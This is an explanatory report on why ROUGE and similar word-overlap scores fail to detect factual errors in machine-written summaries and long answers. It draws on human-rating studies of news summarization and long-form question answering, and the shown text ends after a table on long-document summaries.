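# Why ROUGE and other word-overlap scores miss factual errors in long AI-written text, and when human ratings are needed

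## What ROUGE counts and what a factual error is

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of scores for grading computer-written text, most often summaries. The score is higher when the text shares more words and phrases with a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same task. Chin-Yew Lin of the University of Southern California published ROUGE in 2004, and researchers later applied it to other generated text, including long answers to questions.

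Researchers use ROUGE mostly because it is cheaper than human evaluation. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, call human judgement the gold standard for almost every text-generation task, but also expensive, which is why researchers use automatic scores for everyday work. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, found that every paper introducing a new summarization model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and that 69 percent used nothing else.

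ROUGE does not check whether a statement is true. This was reasonable at first, because most summarizers of the early 2000s copied sentences from the document. Copied sentences are seldom false, so evaluators mainly needed to know whether a program had picked the right content. In *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*, Lin and Hovy had already tried counting shared phrases on summaries from a 2001 evaluation campaign, and the counts tracked human judgements well enough to encourage them. Later systems write their own sentences, which can get the topic, names and tone right but reverse the document's finding.

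### How the counting works

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words: a unigram is one word, a bigram two. ROUGE-1 compares unigrams and ROUGE-2 compares bigrams. For each distinct n-gram, the program takes the smaller of two numbers, its count in the reference and its count in the generated text, and adds these up to get the number of matches. (Taking the smaller number means that a text gains nothing by repeating a word more often than the reference does.) Three figures follow:

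- recall = matches ÷ n-grams in the reference
- precision = matches ÷ n-grams in the generated text
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall falls when the generated text leaves out words from the reference, and precision falls when it adds words that aren't in the reference. F1 combines the two and stays close to the lower one. ROUGE-L replaces the count of matches with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Papers most often report the F1 versions of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

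BLEU, a machine translation score introduced two years before ROUGE, also counts matching n-grams but measures precision, the share of the generated text's n-grams that occur in the reference. It usually calculates this share separately for runs of one, two, three and four words, then takes the geometric mean. If the output is shorter than the reference, BLEU multiplies the result by a factor below 1. In this report, "overlap score" means any score of this kind.

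The reference sentence in this example is "The drug reduced deaths by 12 percent in patients over 65", which has eleven words and ten bigrams. Each sentence in the table also has eleven words, so its recall, precision and F1 are equal.

| Generated sentence | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug increased deaths by 12 percent in patients over 65 | No | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
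| The drug cut deaths by 12 percent in patients over 65 | Yes | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| The drug reduced deaths by 65 percent in patients over 12 | No | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Among older people, mortality fell by about an eighth with treatment | Yes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

In the first row, ten of the eleven words match (10/11 = 0.91). The wrong verb breaks the two bigrams that contain it, so eight of the ten bigrams match (0.80). The second row gets the same scores because neither "cut" nor "increased" appears in the reference. The third row contains every word of the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is perfect even though its claim is badly wrong. The true paraphrase in the bottom row shares only one word with the reference, "by".

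### Why a wrong word costs so little

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, attribute this insensitivity partly to the fact that overlap scores give every n-gram the same weight, although a few n-grams carry most of the meaning. They compare "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" with the same sentence with "not" added after "am". With the plain sentence as the reference, the negated one has a ROUGE-1 precision of 7/8, an F1 of 0.93 and a recall of 7/7, so reporting recall alone would give the contradiction a perfect score.

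Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information*, measured how much of a typical ROUGE score comes from words that carry the content. They used summaries from evaluation campaigns in which experts had marked every phrase that expressed the same unit of information as a phrase in another summary. They then calculated what share of the word matches behind each ROUGE-1 score joined two phrases with the same marking. The average on the 2008 data was 25 percent, which is an upper bound because they resolved every ambiguous match in ROUGE's favour.

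Deutsch and Roth also sorted the matches by type. Stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of", supplied 54.6 percent of the ROUGE-1 score on the 2008 summaries and 48.4 percent on a set of news summaries. Numerals supplied 1.5 and 2.5 percent, respectively, and matches in which a verb, its subject and its object all lined up supplied 0.3 and 1.5 percent. They conclude that ROUGE mainly measures whether two summaries discuss the same topic. They tested ROUGE against information shared with the reference, which is different from factual accuracy. But false summaries are usually on topic, and because numerals supply only about 2 percent of the score, a wrong number can lower it only slightly.

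A one-word error lowers ROUGE less in a longer text. Suppose a 300-word answer matches a 300-word reference except that it has "increased" where the reference has "reduced". ROUGE-1 drops from 1 to 299/300, a loss of about 0.003, compared with 0.09 for the same error in the eleven-word sentence. ROUGE-2 drops by about 0.007, because two of the 299 bigrams no longer match. Ten false claims of one wrong word each would lower ROUGE-1 by 0.033.

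Real answers never match a reference that closely, but the score still barely responds to errors. If only half the words match, one more mismatch still moves the score by a third of a hundredth. If the error falls in a passage that the reference doesn't cover, the original word was probably not a match anyway, and the score may not move. In a long reference, "increased" may also appear in an unrelated sentence, and then ROUGE-1 can count the wrong word as a match. Harmless rewording can lower the score more than an error does. Replacing the drug sentence in the long answer with its true paraphrase removes up to ten matches, as large a loss as the ten false claims cause.

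*GO FIGURE* (2020), a framework that tests factuality scores by planting controlled errors in text, also found that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L fail to measure factual inconsistency accurately across different kinds of text. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* points out that planted errors rarely resemble the mistakes real summarizers make, so these tests show that ROUGE can overlook errors, but not how well it detects the errors that systems actually produce. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025) report ROUGE for their summaries of long stories, but only as a reference point for similar wording, and they stress that it was not designed to capture factual accuracy.

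### The reference, the source and the world

Better weights would not solve everything, because ROUGE compares a generated summary with another summary and never uses the source, the document being summarized. The natural way to check a summary is to read it against that source.

"Factually correct" can mean two things. A text is faithful if its source supports what it states, and factual if what it states is true of the world, whether or not the source mentions it. If a trial report misprints a 21 percent reduction in deaths as 12 percent, a summary that repeats "12 percent" is faithful but not factual. A summary that correctly calls the drug a statin, when the report never mentions its class, is factual but, strictly, not faithful.

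The terms draw heavily on *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which defines a hallucination in a summary as a span of words that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document don't count. In one example, the source article reports how Zac Goldsmith became the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and a model's summary places the election in 2016. The year is right, but the article doesn't give it, so Maynez and colleagues class it as a factual hallucination. When a generated text has no source, as when a chatbot answers from memory, "hallucination" means false content.

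When a statement fails the check against the source, either the source contradicts it, as the trial report contradicts "increased deaths", or the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Statements of the second kind are unsupported, and may be true or false. A rater, meaning a person who judges generated texts, can identify a contradiction from the source alone, but has to look elsewhere to find out whether an unsupported statement is true.

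Maynez and colleagues classify these errors slightly differently, by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material that is in the source, and an extrinsic one adds material that is not. In the Goldsmith case, one model wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic because Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article, but nothing there indicates that Khan is a former mayor. Another model named the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because "Nigel" appears nowhere in the article. The two pairs of terms overlap a good deal but are not interchangeable, because an intrinsic hallucination may contradict the source or may only go beyond it.

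Maynez and colleagues think a summary can include true information that is missing from the source if this makes the summary better, but they acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on whether to count such additions as errors. As a result, two careful raters can mark the same sentence differently because one is checking whether it is faithful to the source and the other whether it is true.

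Overlap scores cannot separate any of these cases, and they can be higher for the wrong one. The journalist's summary of the Goldsmith article, which served as the reference, also contained "2016", so a model that guesses the year gains a match that a model using only the article would miss. Wang and colleagues found that reference summaries in the same collection of BBC articles often contain facts, such as first names, that are missing from the article text. They had to add the reference summary back to the article before human raters could judge the generated summaries fairly.

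### One reference for many good answers

There is usually more than one good way to summarize a document or answer a question, but many datasets hold only one reference for each. Wang and colleagues call comparison with one reference "woefully inadequate" for such tasks. Lin and Hovy had earlier concluded that the field needed more reference summaries because people agreed so little with one another in the 2001 evaluation. Writing more references takes time and money. The writer of a long answer can also choose among many facts and put them in many orders, so even a handful of references would cover only a small part of the possible good answers.

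Adding more references would also fix only half of the problem, because it raises the scores of true statements in unusual words without lowering the scores of false statements that copy most of a reference's wording. Suppose someone adds the paraphrase about older people and mortality as a second reference for the drug sentence, and the program keeps the higher of the two scores. The paraphrase now correctly gets 1.00, but the false sentence "The drug increased deaths by 12 percent in patients over 65" still gets 0.91 from the first reference.

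Scores that match words by similarity have much the same limit. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a score of the same name that still uses a reference but doesn't require words to match exactly. A language model called BERT, or a relative of it, turns each word (or piece of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on both the word and the sentence around it. The program then pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word in the generated text, measuring similarity by the angle between their vectors. Recall is the average similarity over the reference's words. Precision is the average over the generated text's words, each paired with the most similar word in the reference, and the two combine into F1 as before.

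BERTScore helps with paraphrase. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", but BERTScore can credit "imported" as a near match for "foreign".

BERTScore also helps somewhat with word order. Zhang and colleagues tested whether several scores could tell true paraphrases from sentence pairs that use almost the same words to mean different things, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured this by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true paraphrase outscores a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ordinary question pairs, ROUGE-L reached 0.74 and BERTScore 0.76. On the word-swapped pairs, ROUGE-L fell to 0.54 and BERTScore to 0.69.

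But facts are another matter, and Zhang and colleagues are frank that BERTScore "finds it difficult to detect factual errors". They ranked 560 machine translations by similarity to their references, from 1 for the most similar to 560 for the least. In one pair the reference spoke of people who lacked knowledge of the German language, and the translation had them lacking English. Human judges put that pair at 558. BERTScore put it at 131. In another, where the translation changed Monday to Tuesday, people gave rank 413 and BERTScore 135. (BLEU did even worse there, at 55.)

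Language models learn the vectors from the contexts in which words appear. "Monday" and "Tuesday" appear in nearly the same contexts, as do "increased" and "reduced". Words that could replace each other in a sentence without sounding odd therefore tend to get similar vectors. A plausible factual error is very often such a replacement, so the wrong word's vector tends to be close to the right word's.

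### Testing a score against human judgement

Researchers average ROUGE over hundreds of outputs rather than using it to check one sentence about one drug. That average could be useful, even though no single comparison measures truth, if the systems whose outputs differ most from the references also make the most things up. The usual way to test this is to have people rate a set of texts and see whether ROUGE ranks them in the same order.

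Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed). Two common versions are Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of texts that both orderings place the same way round, minus the number they place opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is based on the difference between each text's two ranks. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6D ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of texts and D is the sum of the squares of those differences.

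Suppose people rank four summaries A, B, C, D from most to least accurate, and a score ranks them B, A, D, C. The two orderings agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two (A with B, C with D), so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Every summary is one rank out of place, so the squared rank differences add up to 4 and rho is 1 − 24/60, or 0.60. The two coefficients differ on the same data, so a tau of 0.33 doesn't mean worse agreement than a rho of 0.60. Many papers instead report Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves rather than their ranks and measures how close the relation is to a straight line.

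A score can correlate well with human ratings of fluency or overall quality without measuring factual accuracy, so it matters what the raters were judging. Researchers have long disputed even how well word-overlap scores track overall quality. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

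A metric's correlation with human judgement also depends on whether it is measured across systems or across single texts. A system-level correlation averages each system's scores over all its outputs and then compares the averages. A high correlation is much harder to reach on single texts, because averaging no longer cancels the noise. When Zhang and colleagues tested BLEU on Czech-to-English translation, it had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with human judgement across five systems, but a Kendall correlation of 0.23 on individual sentences. The two statistics are not on the same scale, and five systems are very few, but the gap is wide enough to matter to anyone who wants to know whether a particular answer contains a false claim.

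## One-sentence news summaries: word overlap against human error marking

Maynez and colleagues at Google Research asked trained raters to mark the unsupported words in 2,500 one-sentence news summaries, then compared ROUGE with the marks. The summarized articles came from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. The reference summary for each article is the journalist's own introductory sentence. XSum leaves that sentence out of the article text, so a program can't do well by copying and has to write its own.

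The team drew 500 articles at random and collected five summaries of each, one by the journalist and one by each of four systems, all now obsolete:

- PtGen, a recurrent neural network that can copy single words from the article
- TConvS2S, a convolutional network that also uses the article's topics
- TranS2S, a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) that learned from XSum alone
- BertS2S, a similar Transformer that started from the weights of BERT and so had already learned from a large body of general text

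The study dropped a fifth system, a tuned version of GPT, because its ROUGE and BERTScore were very low, so we can't tell from the results how faithful that system was.

Three raters judged each summary, after two practice rounds. The team told them to ignore the quality of the writing and mark only the spans the article didn't support, labelling each one intrinsic (it misuses material from the article) or extrinsic (it adds material from elsewhere). A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three raters had marked at least one word in common. In a second round, three raters used the article, Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the marked summaries were true. They accepted a summary as factual only if they found evidence for everything in it. The team left the journalists' sentences out of this round because it presumed they were true.

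| Summaries by | ROUGE-1 | Intrinsic (%) | Extrinsic (%) | Either (%) | Faithful (%) | Faithful or factual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 30.0 | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 30.9 | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 32.3 | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| BertS2S | 38.4 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| Journalists | – | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 | – |

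(ROUGE here is multiplied by 100, as in most papers.)

Depending on the system, 73 to 79 percent of summaries contained a hallucination, by a cautious count that included only cases where all three raters agreed. The second round covered every system summary with a mark of any kind, which was 1,869 out of 2,000. Few of the additions were harmless, since only about 7 percent of the hallucinated summaries were factual.

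The last row shows that 76.9 percent of the references were also hallucinated by the same test. Journalists sometimes add things they know that their articles leave out. For example, a journalist might write "President Obama" even if the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting the two. Such additions don't harm readers, but a system can raise its ROUGE score by guessing them, as with "2016" in the Goldsmith summary.

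For the same Goldsmith article, PtGen wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had won the mayoralty. The party, the first name and the result are wrong, yet the summary's ROUGE-1 was 45.7, higher than any system's average. BertS2S correctly wrote that Goldsmith would contest the election, and its summary scored 66.7. ROUGE ranked the two summaries correctly, but a reader couldn't tell from the 45.7 alone that PtGen's summary contained errors.

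### Entailment did better than overlap

Maynez and colleagues then calculated Spearman's rho between several automatic scores and the human judgements of the summaries.

| Score | Correlation with faithful | Correlation with factual |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

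One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. "The drug reduced deaths by 12 percent" entails "Fewer patients died", contradicts "More patients died", and is neutral towards "The drug is a statin". Maynez and colleagues trained a version of BERT on a large set of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They then scored each summary by the model's probability that the article entailed it.

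This score has the advantage of using the article, which ROUGE and BERTScore ignore. It did better even though its classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences, not on whole articles. The question-answering score also uses the article, by generating questions from the summary and checking whether the article gives the same answers, but it was the worst of the six. Maynez and colleagues suspect that errors accumulated from step to step, since a question generated from a false summary can itself contain the false claim. All six scores also did worse on truth than on faithfulness, which is unsurprising because none of them uses anything beyond the article and the reference.

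*FFCI* (2020), which proposes separate scores for different qualities of a summary, reproduced the correlations for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 but got only 0.131 for BERTScore.

### Did ROUGE at least pick the right system?

ROUGE partly matched the human error marking. Of the four systems, BertS2S had the best ROUGE score by six points and was also the most faithful and the most factual, so ROUGE was enough to pick the best system.

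The same system came first on both ROUGE-1 and faithfulness, but ROUGE-1 ranked the other three in exactly the reverse of their faithfulness order. For example, TranS2S beat PtGen on ROUGE-1 (32.3 against 30.0) but was less faithful (20.7 percent against 24.7). Of the six pairs of systems, the two measures put three in the same order and three in the opposite order, so Kendall's tau is 0.

I wouldn't be the first to warn against leaning on this reversal.

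 Maynez and colleagues report that the ROUGE differences among those three systems were not statistically significant, and the gap in faithfulness between PtGen and TranS2S comes to about 20 summaries out of 500. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had new raters judge the same four systems on 250 XSum articles. BertS2S again came out best, with errors in 83.7 percent of its summaries, but PtGen and TranS2S tied at 96.9 percent. (The figures are higher partly because two raters out of three were enough to count an error.)

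A second experiment by Maynez and colleagues is better evidence that ROUGE and faithfulness can move in opposite directions. For each article, they kept whichever of the four systems' summaries had the highest entailment probability. Compared with always using BertS2S, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9 to 31.5 percent, and the share that were faithful or factual from 34.7 to 38.6 percent. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, so a developer who judged the change by ROUGE would have rejected it.

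Some of that fall was bound to happen because three of the four systems had much lower ROUGE scores to begin with. When the team trained the classifier further on the raters' marks, faithfulness rose slightly to 31.7 percent and ROUGE-1 recovered to 37.3. They also warn that entailment is easy to game. An article entails its own first sentence, so a program could get a perfect score by copying that sentence every time. They therefore recommend combining entailment with a reference-based score such as ROUGE.

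### Which errors went unseen

*GO FIGURE* inserted one, two or three errors into reference summaries and scored the results against the source article instead of a reference. On XSum, the intact summaries had an average ROUGE-1 of 10.61, which is low because one sentence can share only so many words with a whole article. Three errors in names or other entities lowered the average to 10.33. Summaries of unrelated articles averaged 5.44, so three such errors lowered the score by about a twentieth as much as summarizing the wrong article. For other kinds of errors, such as "decreased" in place of "increased", ROUGE-1 moved in the wrong direction, rising with each error to an average of 10.92 with three. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3 fell as errors accumulated, but only slightly.

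In the same project, people also marked the errors in 250 XSum summaries written by a model called T5. A useful score should go down as errors go up, so its correlation with errors should be strongly negative. The correlation was +0.07 for both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, −0.10 for ROUGE-2 and −0.12 for ROUGE-3, and none of these differs significantly from zero. For BERTScore, it was −0.17.

Pagnoni and colleagues studied the types of mistakes in 2,250 summaries, 1,000 from XSum and 1,250 from CNN/DailyMail, a news collection whose summaries average three sentences. Three raters judged each sentence and, if it was wrong, chose the type of error. The examples below assume the source reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019.

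| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong verb | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019 |
| Wrong person or thing | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Wrong time, place or manner | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 |
| Unclear or wrong reference | "They" with nobody for it to refer to |
| Wrong link between statements | Human trials come first, then DNA sequencing |
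| Not in the article | China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Meaningless grammar | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started |

ROUGE-1 had a Pearson correlation of 0.14 with the human judgements over all the data, 0.15 on XSum and 0.12 on CNN/DailyMail. To find out which errors produced such correlations, Pagnoni and colleagues left out one group of errors at a time and recalculated. Most of ROUGE-L's correlation came from material from outside the article and broken grammar (the last two rows of the table). Errors in references and links between statements contributed little. The correlation rose when they left out wrong verbs, wrong names and wrong dates (the first three rows), which means that these errors had been lowering it. They are also the errors most likely to mislead a reader, because the rest of the sentence looks right. Wrong names and things were the most common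 type in the data.

Entailment did less well in these results than in the first study. FactCC, an entailment classifier trained on artificial errors in CNN/DailyMail, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.36 on that collection but only 0.07 on XSum, below ROUGE-1. Its Spearman correlation on XSum, however, was 0.25, compared with 0.09 for ROUGE-1. Pagnoni and colleagues attribute the weak XSum results to the many claims there that come from outside the article. An entailment classifier can do much better than ROUGE on one set of errors but not on another.

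### Why ROUGE looks better on averages

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) reported much higher figures. Three experts rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency, which means that the article supports everything in the summary. The experts agreed well only after a second round in which they revisited their disagreements. Fabbri and colleagues then compared each system's average ratings with its average ROUGE scores, using eleven reference summaries per article. Kendall's tau with consistency was 0.53 for ROUGE-1, 0.59 for ROUGE-2 and 0.71 for ROUGE-3, but only 0.15 for ROUGE-L.

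Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, compared scores with ratings for each of 1,200 of the same summaries. ROUGE-1 had a Pearson correlation of 0.20 with the ratings and a Spearman's rho of 0.18. The coefficients and the selection of systems differ from those in the earlier comparison, but those differences are unlikely to explain a drop of this size.

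Averaging probably explains most of the difference between the summary-level and system-level correlations. Suppose that systems differ in quality with a variance of 1, and that each summary's ROUGE score and human rating both equal its system's quality plus independent random noise with a variance of 9. Across single summaries, the Pearson correlation between the two is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. Averaging 100 summaries per system reduces the noise variance to 9/100 and raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.09), or 0.92. ROUGE could therefore rank the systems well even if it were a poor guide to the quality of any one summary.

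The other reason is that systems differ in ways that affect both numbers. On CNN/DailyMail, the main difference is how much they copy from the article. Fabbri and colleagues measured the average length of the passages each system copied. This measure uses no reference summary, yet its tau with consistency was 0.65, higher than ROUGE-1's. Summary length alone reached 0.43. Copied text is nearly always faithful and tends to share long runs of words with the references, so ROUGE-3 can rank systems by faithfulness without detecting any false statements.

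This does not hold for systems that produce summaries in different ways. The simplest method in the study, which takes the first three sentences of the article, had a ROUGE-1 of 39.9 and a consistency rating of 4.98 out of 5. A system called Improve-abs, which its designers had rewarded for using new phrases, also had a ROUGE-1 of 39.9 and scored higher on ROUGE-L, but its consistency rating was 3.27.

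Pagnoni and colleagues used partial correlation to keep such habits from affecting their results. In effect, they subtracted each system's average from its summaries' scores and ratings and correlated what was left. Their correlations are so low partly because they measure only whether ROUGE scores a system's better summaries higher than its worse ones.

You can also pool every summary from every system, compare the systems on one article at a time and average the results, or compare the articles within one system at a time. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) tried twelve combinations of grouping and correlation coefficient and found that any two ranked the automatic scores differently. A correlation between ROUGE and human judgement therefore means little unless you know how the researchers grouped the summaries.

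System averages also make ROUGE look more reliable than it is, because they include easy comparisons between very good and very bad systems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that a new system typically beat the previous best by about 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. When they kept only the pairs of systems in the Fabbri data that were within that margin, Kendall's tau between ROUGE and human ratings fell from 0.45 to 0.08. On a second dataset it fell from 0.73 to 0. The exact values are uncertain because few pairs were that close. The human ratings also measured relevance and content, not consistency. Still, a half-point gain in ROUGE hardly indicates better content, so there is little reason to trust it as a sign of better accuracy.

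### Newer models and better references

By 2023 the best language models were far more faithful than the XSum references. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had crowd workers rate ten models, two older systems and the references. On XSum, the references scored 0.37 out of 1 for faithfulness, while an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 scored 0.97. That model's score dropped to 0.77 when the researchers gave it five XSum references as examples to imitate.

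With references like these, ROUGE-L tended to score less faithful systems higher. Across systems, Kendall's tau between ROUGE-L and faithfulness was −0.27 on XSum, compared with 0.54 on CNN/DailyMail, where the references scored 0.84 for faithfulness. The team then paid freelance writers to summarize 50 articles from each collection. With the freelancers' summaries as references, the correlation on XSum became clearly positive.

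So bad references explain a good part of ROUGE's failure on XSum, at least when it is used to rank systems, but not all of it. The CNN/DailyMail references were much more faithful, and Pagnoni and colleagues still found a correlation of only 0.12 for single summaries there.

*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) found that reference summaries written by language models also bring reference-based scores closer to human ratings of relevance and coherence. It uses BERTScore for those two qualities and a separate model, HHEM-2.1-Open, to check each summary's factual consistency with the article.

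## Long answers and long-document summaries

A question that needs a paragraph to answer has many more acceptable answers than a news article has acceptable one-sentence summaries. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) tested ROUGE-L on such questions by scoring texts that did not answer them. The questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask things like how jellyfish function without brains. Other users' replies serve as references, about twelve per question, and a generated answer's score is the highest it gets against any one of them.

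### Copying the question beat real systems

One of the empty texts was the question itself, copied five times. The other was a randomly chosen answer to a different question in the training data. Krishna and colleagues compared these with two published systems, RAG and BART + DPR, which search Wikipedia and pass the results to a language model called BART. They also scored human-written answers and their own system, which then topped the public leaderboard.

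| Text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Human answer with the highest ROUGE-L | 26.2 |

The copied question outscored both published systems. On a separate set of test questions, it beat RAG (16.9 against 14.1) and came just behind BART + DPR (17.4). For one question about shielding electronics from solar flares, a random reply about "fast lanes" and "slow lanes" scored 19.4, higher than a person's answer at 18.6.

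The human scores are probably a little too low, because Reddit users can read the earlier replies and may want to add something different, which makes their answers overlap less than independent ones would. But that doesn't explain why a text with no answer in it scored so well.

Repetition helps because ROUGE-L counts matching words that appear in the same order, and each new copy can add matches. Suppose the question is "Why is the sky blue" and the reference is "The sky is blue because the air scatters blue light". The longest common subsequence has three words ("the sky blue"), so precision is 3/5, recall is 3/10 and F1 is 0.40. Writing the question twice extends the subsequence to five words ("the sky is the blue"). Precision and recall are then both 5/10, and F1 rises to 0.50. A third copy raises recall to 6/10 but lowers precision to 6/15, so F1 falls to 0.48. Real ELI5 references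 are much longer, so more copies can help before the score starts to fall.

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether their system used the Wikipedia paragraphs it retrieved. When they replaced these with random paragraphs, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.42 to 24.20. That small change may have been accurate, because human raters also saw little difference: 40 percent preferred the answers written with the retrieved paragraphs, 33 percent preferred those written with random ones, and the rest had no preference. The system was apparently not using the retrieved paragraphs. One likely reason is that at least 81 percent of a sample of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data, so the system had already been trained on answers to most of them. Still, anyone who looked only at the leaderboard would have concluded that the system was good at answering from evidence.

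### Raters chose the answer they preferred

Volunteers who compared the system's answers with the longest human answers preferred the human answer in 68 percent of comparisons and the system's in 14 percent, and judged the other 18 percent ties. ROUGE-L scored the system's answers higher than the human ones.

But the volunteers were asked which answer they preferred, not which was more accurate. In interviews afterwards, they told the researchers that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but that one eventually drifted off topic. Most were computer science graduate students, and they found it hard to assess correctness on unfamiliar subjects, even with access to Wikipedia. They spent about two minutes on each pair. The 68 to 14 result is therefore good evidence that ROUGE-L doesn't match readers' preferences, but it provides little evidence about factual errors. *Deep Research,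 Shallow Evaluation* (2026) similarly concludes that pairwise preferences are fine for comparing whole systems, but that testing a score for one particular quality requires annotation designed for that quality.

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the field. The experts made 260 judgements on 140 pairs of answers. Some pairs contained a popular Reddit answer and one by GPT-3, and others contained two Reddit answers. The experts wrote a paragraph explaining each choice, and each question took them 15 to 30 minutes.

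Xu and colleagues then read 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 by crowdworkers who had rated WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web before answering. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. One expert, for example, marked down an answer for claiming that blood thinners break up clots, which they can't do. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Brevity and specific detail swayed the crowdworkers more often than the experts. The two groups answered different sets of questions, which may account for some of the gap. Even for the experts, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to follow.

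The expert preferences therefore mix accuracy with several other things. ROUGE gave the higher score to the preferred answer in 58 percent of pairs, while choosing the longer answer matched the expert preference in 68 percent. Two experts agreed with each other about 80 percent of the time. The experts also preferred GPT-3's answers to the popular Reddit answers in 62 percent of comparisons, so similarity to a Reddit answer is a doubtful goal.

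For accuracy, Xu and colleagues used smaller sets of ratings from the WebGPT study and from Krishna and colleagues, in which people judged which of two answers was more factual. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method agreed with the rater. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

| Method | WebGPT against a person | Krishna study: system against a person | Krishna study: two systems |
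|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| BERTScore | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Choose the longer answer | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| QAFactEval | 0.69 | – | – |

ROUGE did worse than guessing at picking the more factual answer when one of the two was written by a person. In the Krishna data, raters judged the human answer more factual in 95 percent of these pairs, but human answers tended to score lower on ROUGE. Of the methods compared, only QAFactEval, a question-answering score, used evidence documents.

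I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages, because the raters weren't experts and only one judged each pair. A rater who can't check a technical claim may well trust whichever answer reads better. Still, none of the three columns supports using ROUGE as a test of accuracy.

### ROUGE could track relevance in long summaries

ROUGE has a better record on summaries of long documents when it is used to judge what the summaries cover. In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022), Koh, Ju and colleagues had twelve systems each summarize 17 scientific papers and 17 US government reports. The systems were built on BART or a similar model, PEGASUS, and produced 408 summaries of 5 to 15 sentences.

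Three raters judged every summary for relevance and factual consistency. Relevance was the percentage of the reference summary's main ideas that also appeared in the generated summary. Factual consistency was the percentage of the generated summary's sentences that agreed with the source document. Raters judged this using the error types from Pagnoni and colleagues' news study. The table gives Pearson correlations between these ratings and the automatic scores.

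| Score | Relevance: papers | Relevance: reports | Consistency: papers | Consistency: reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.14 | 0.43 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.38 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
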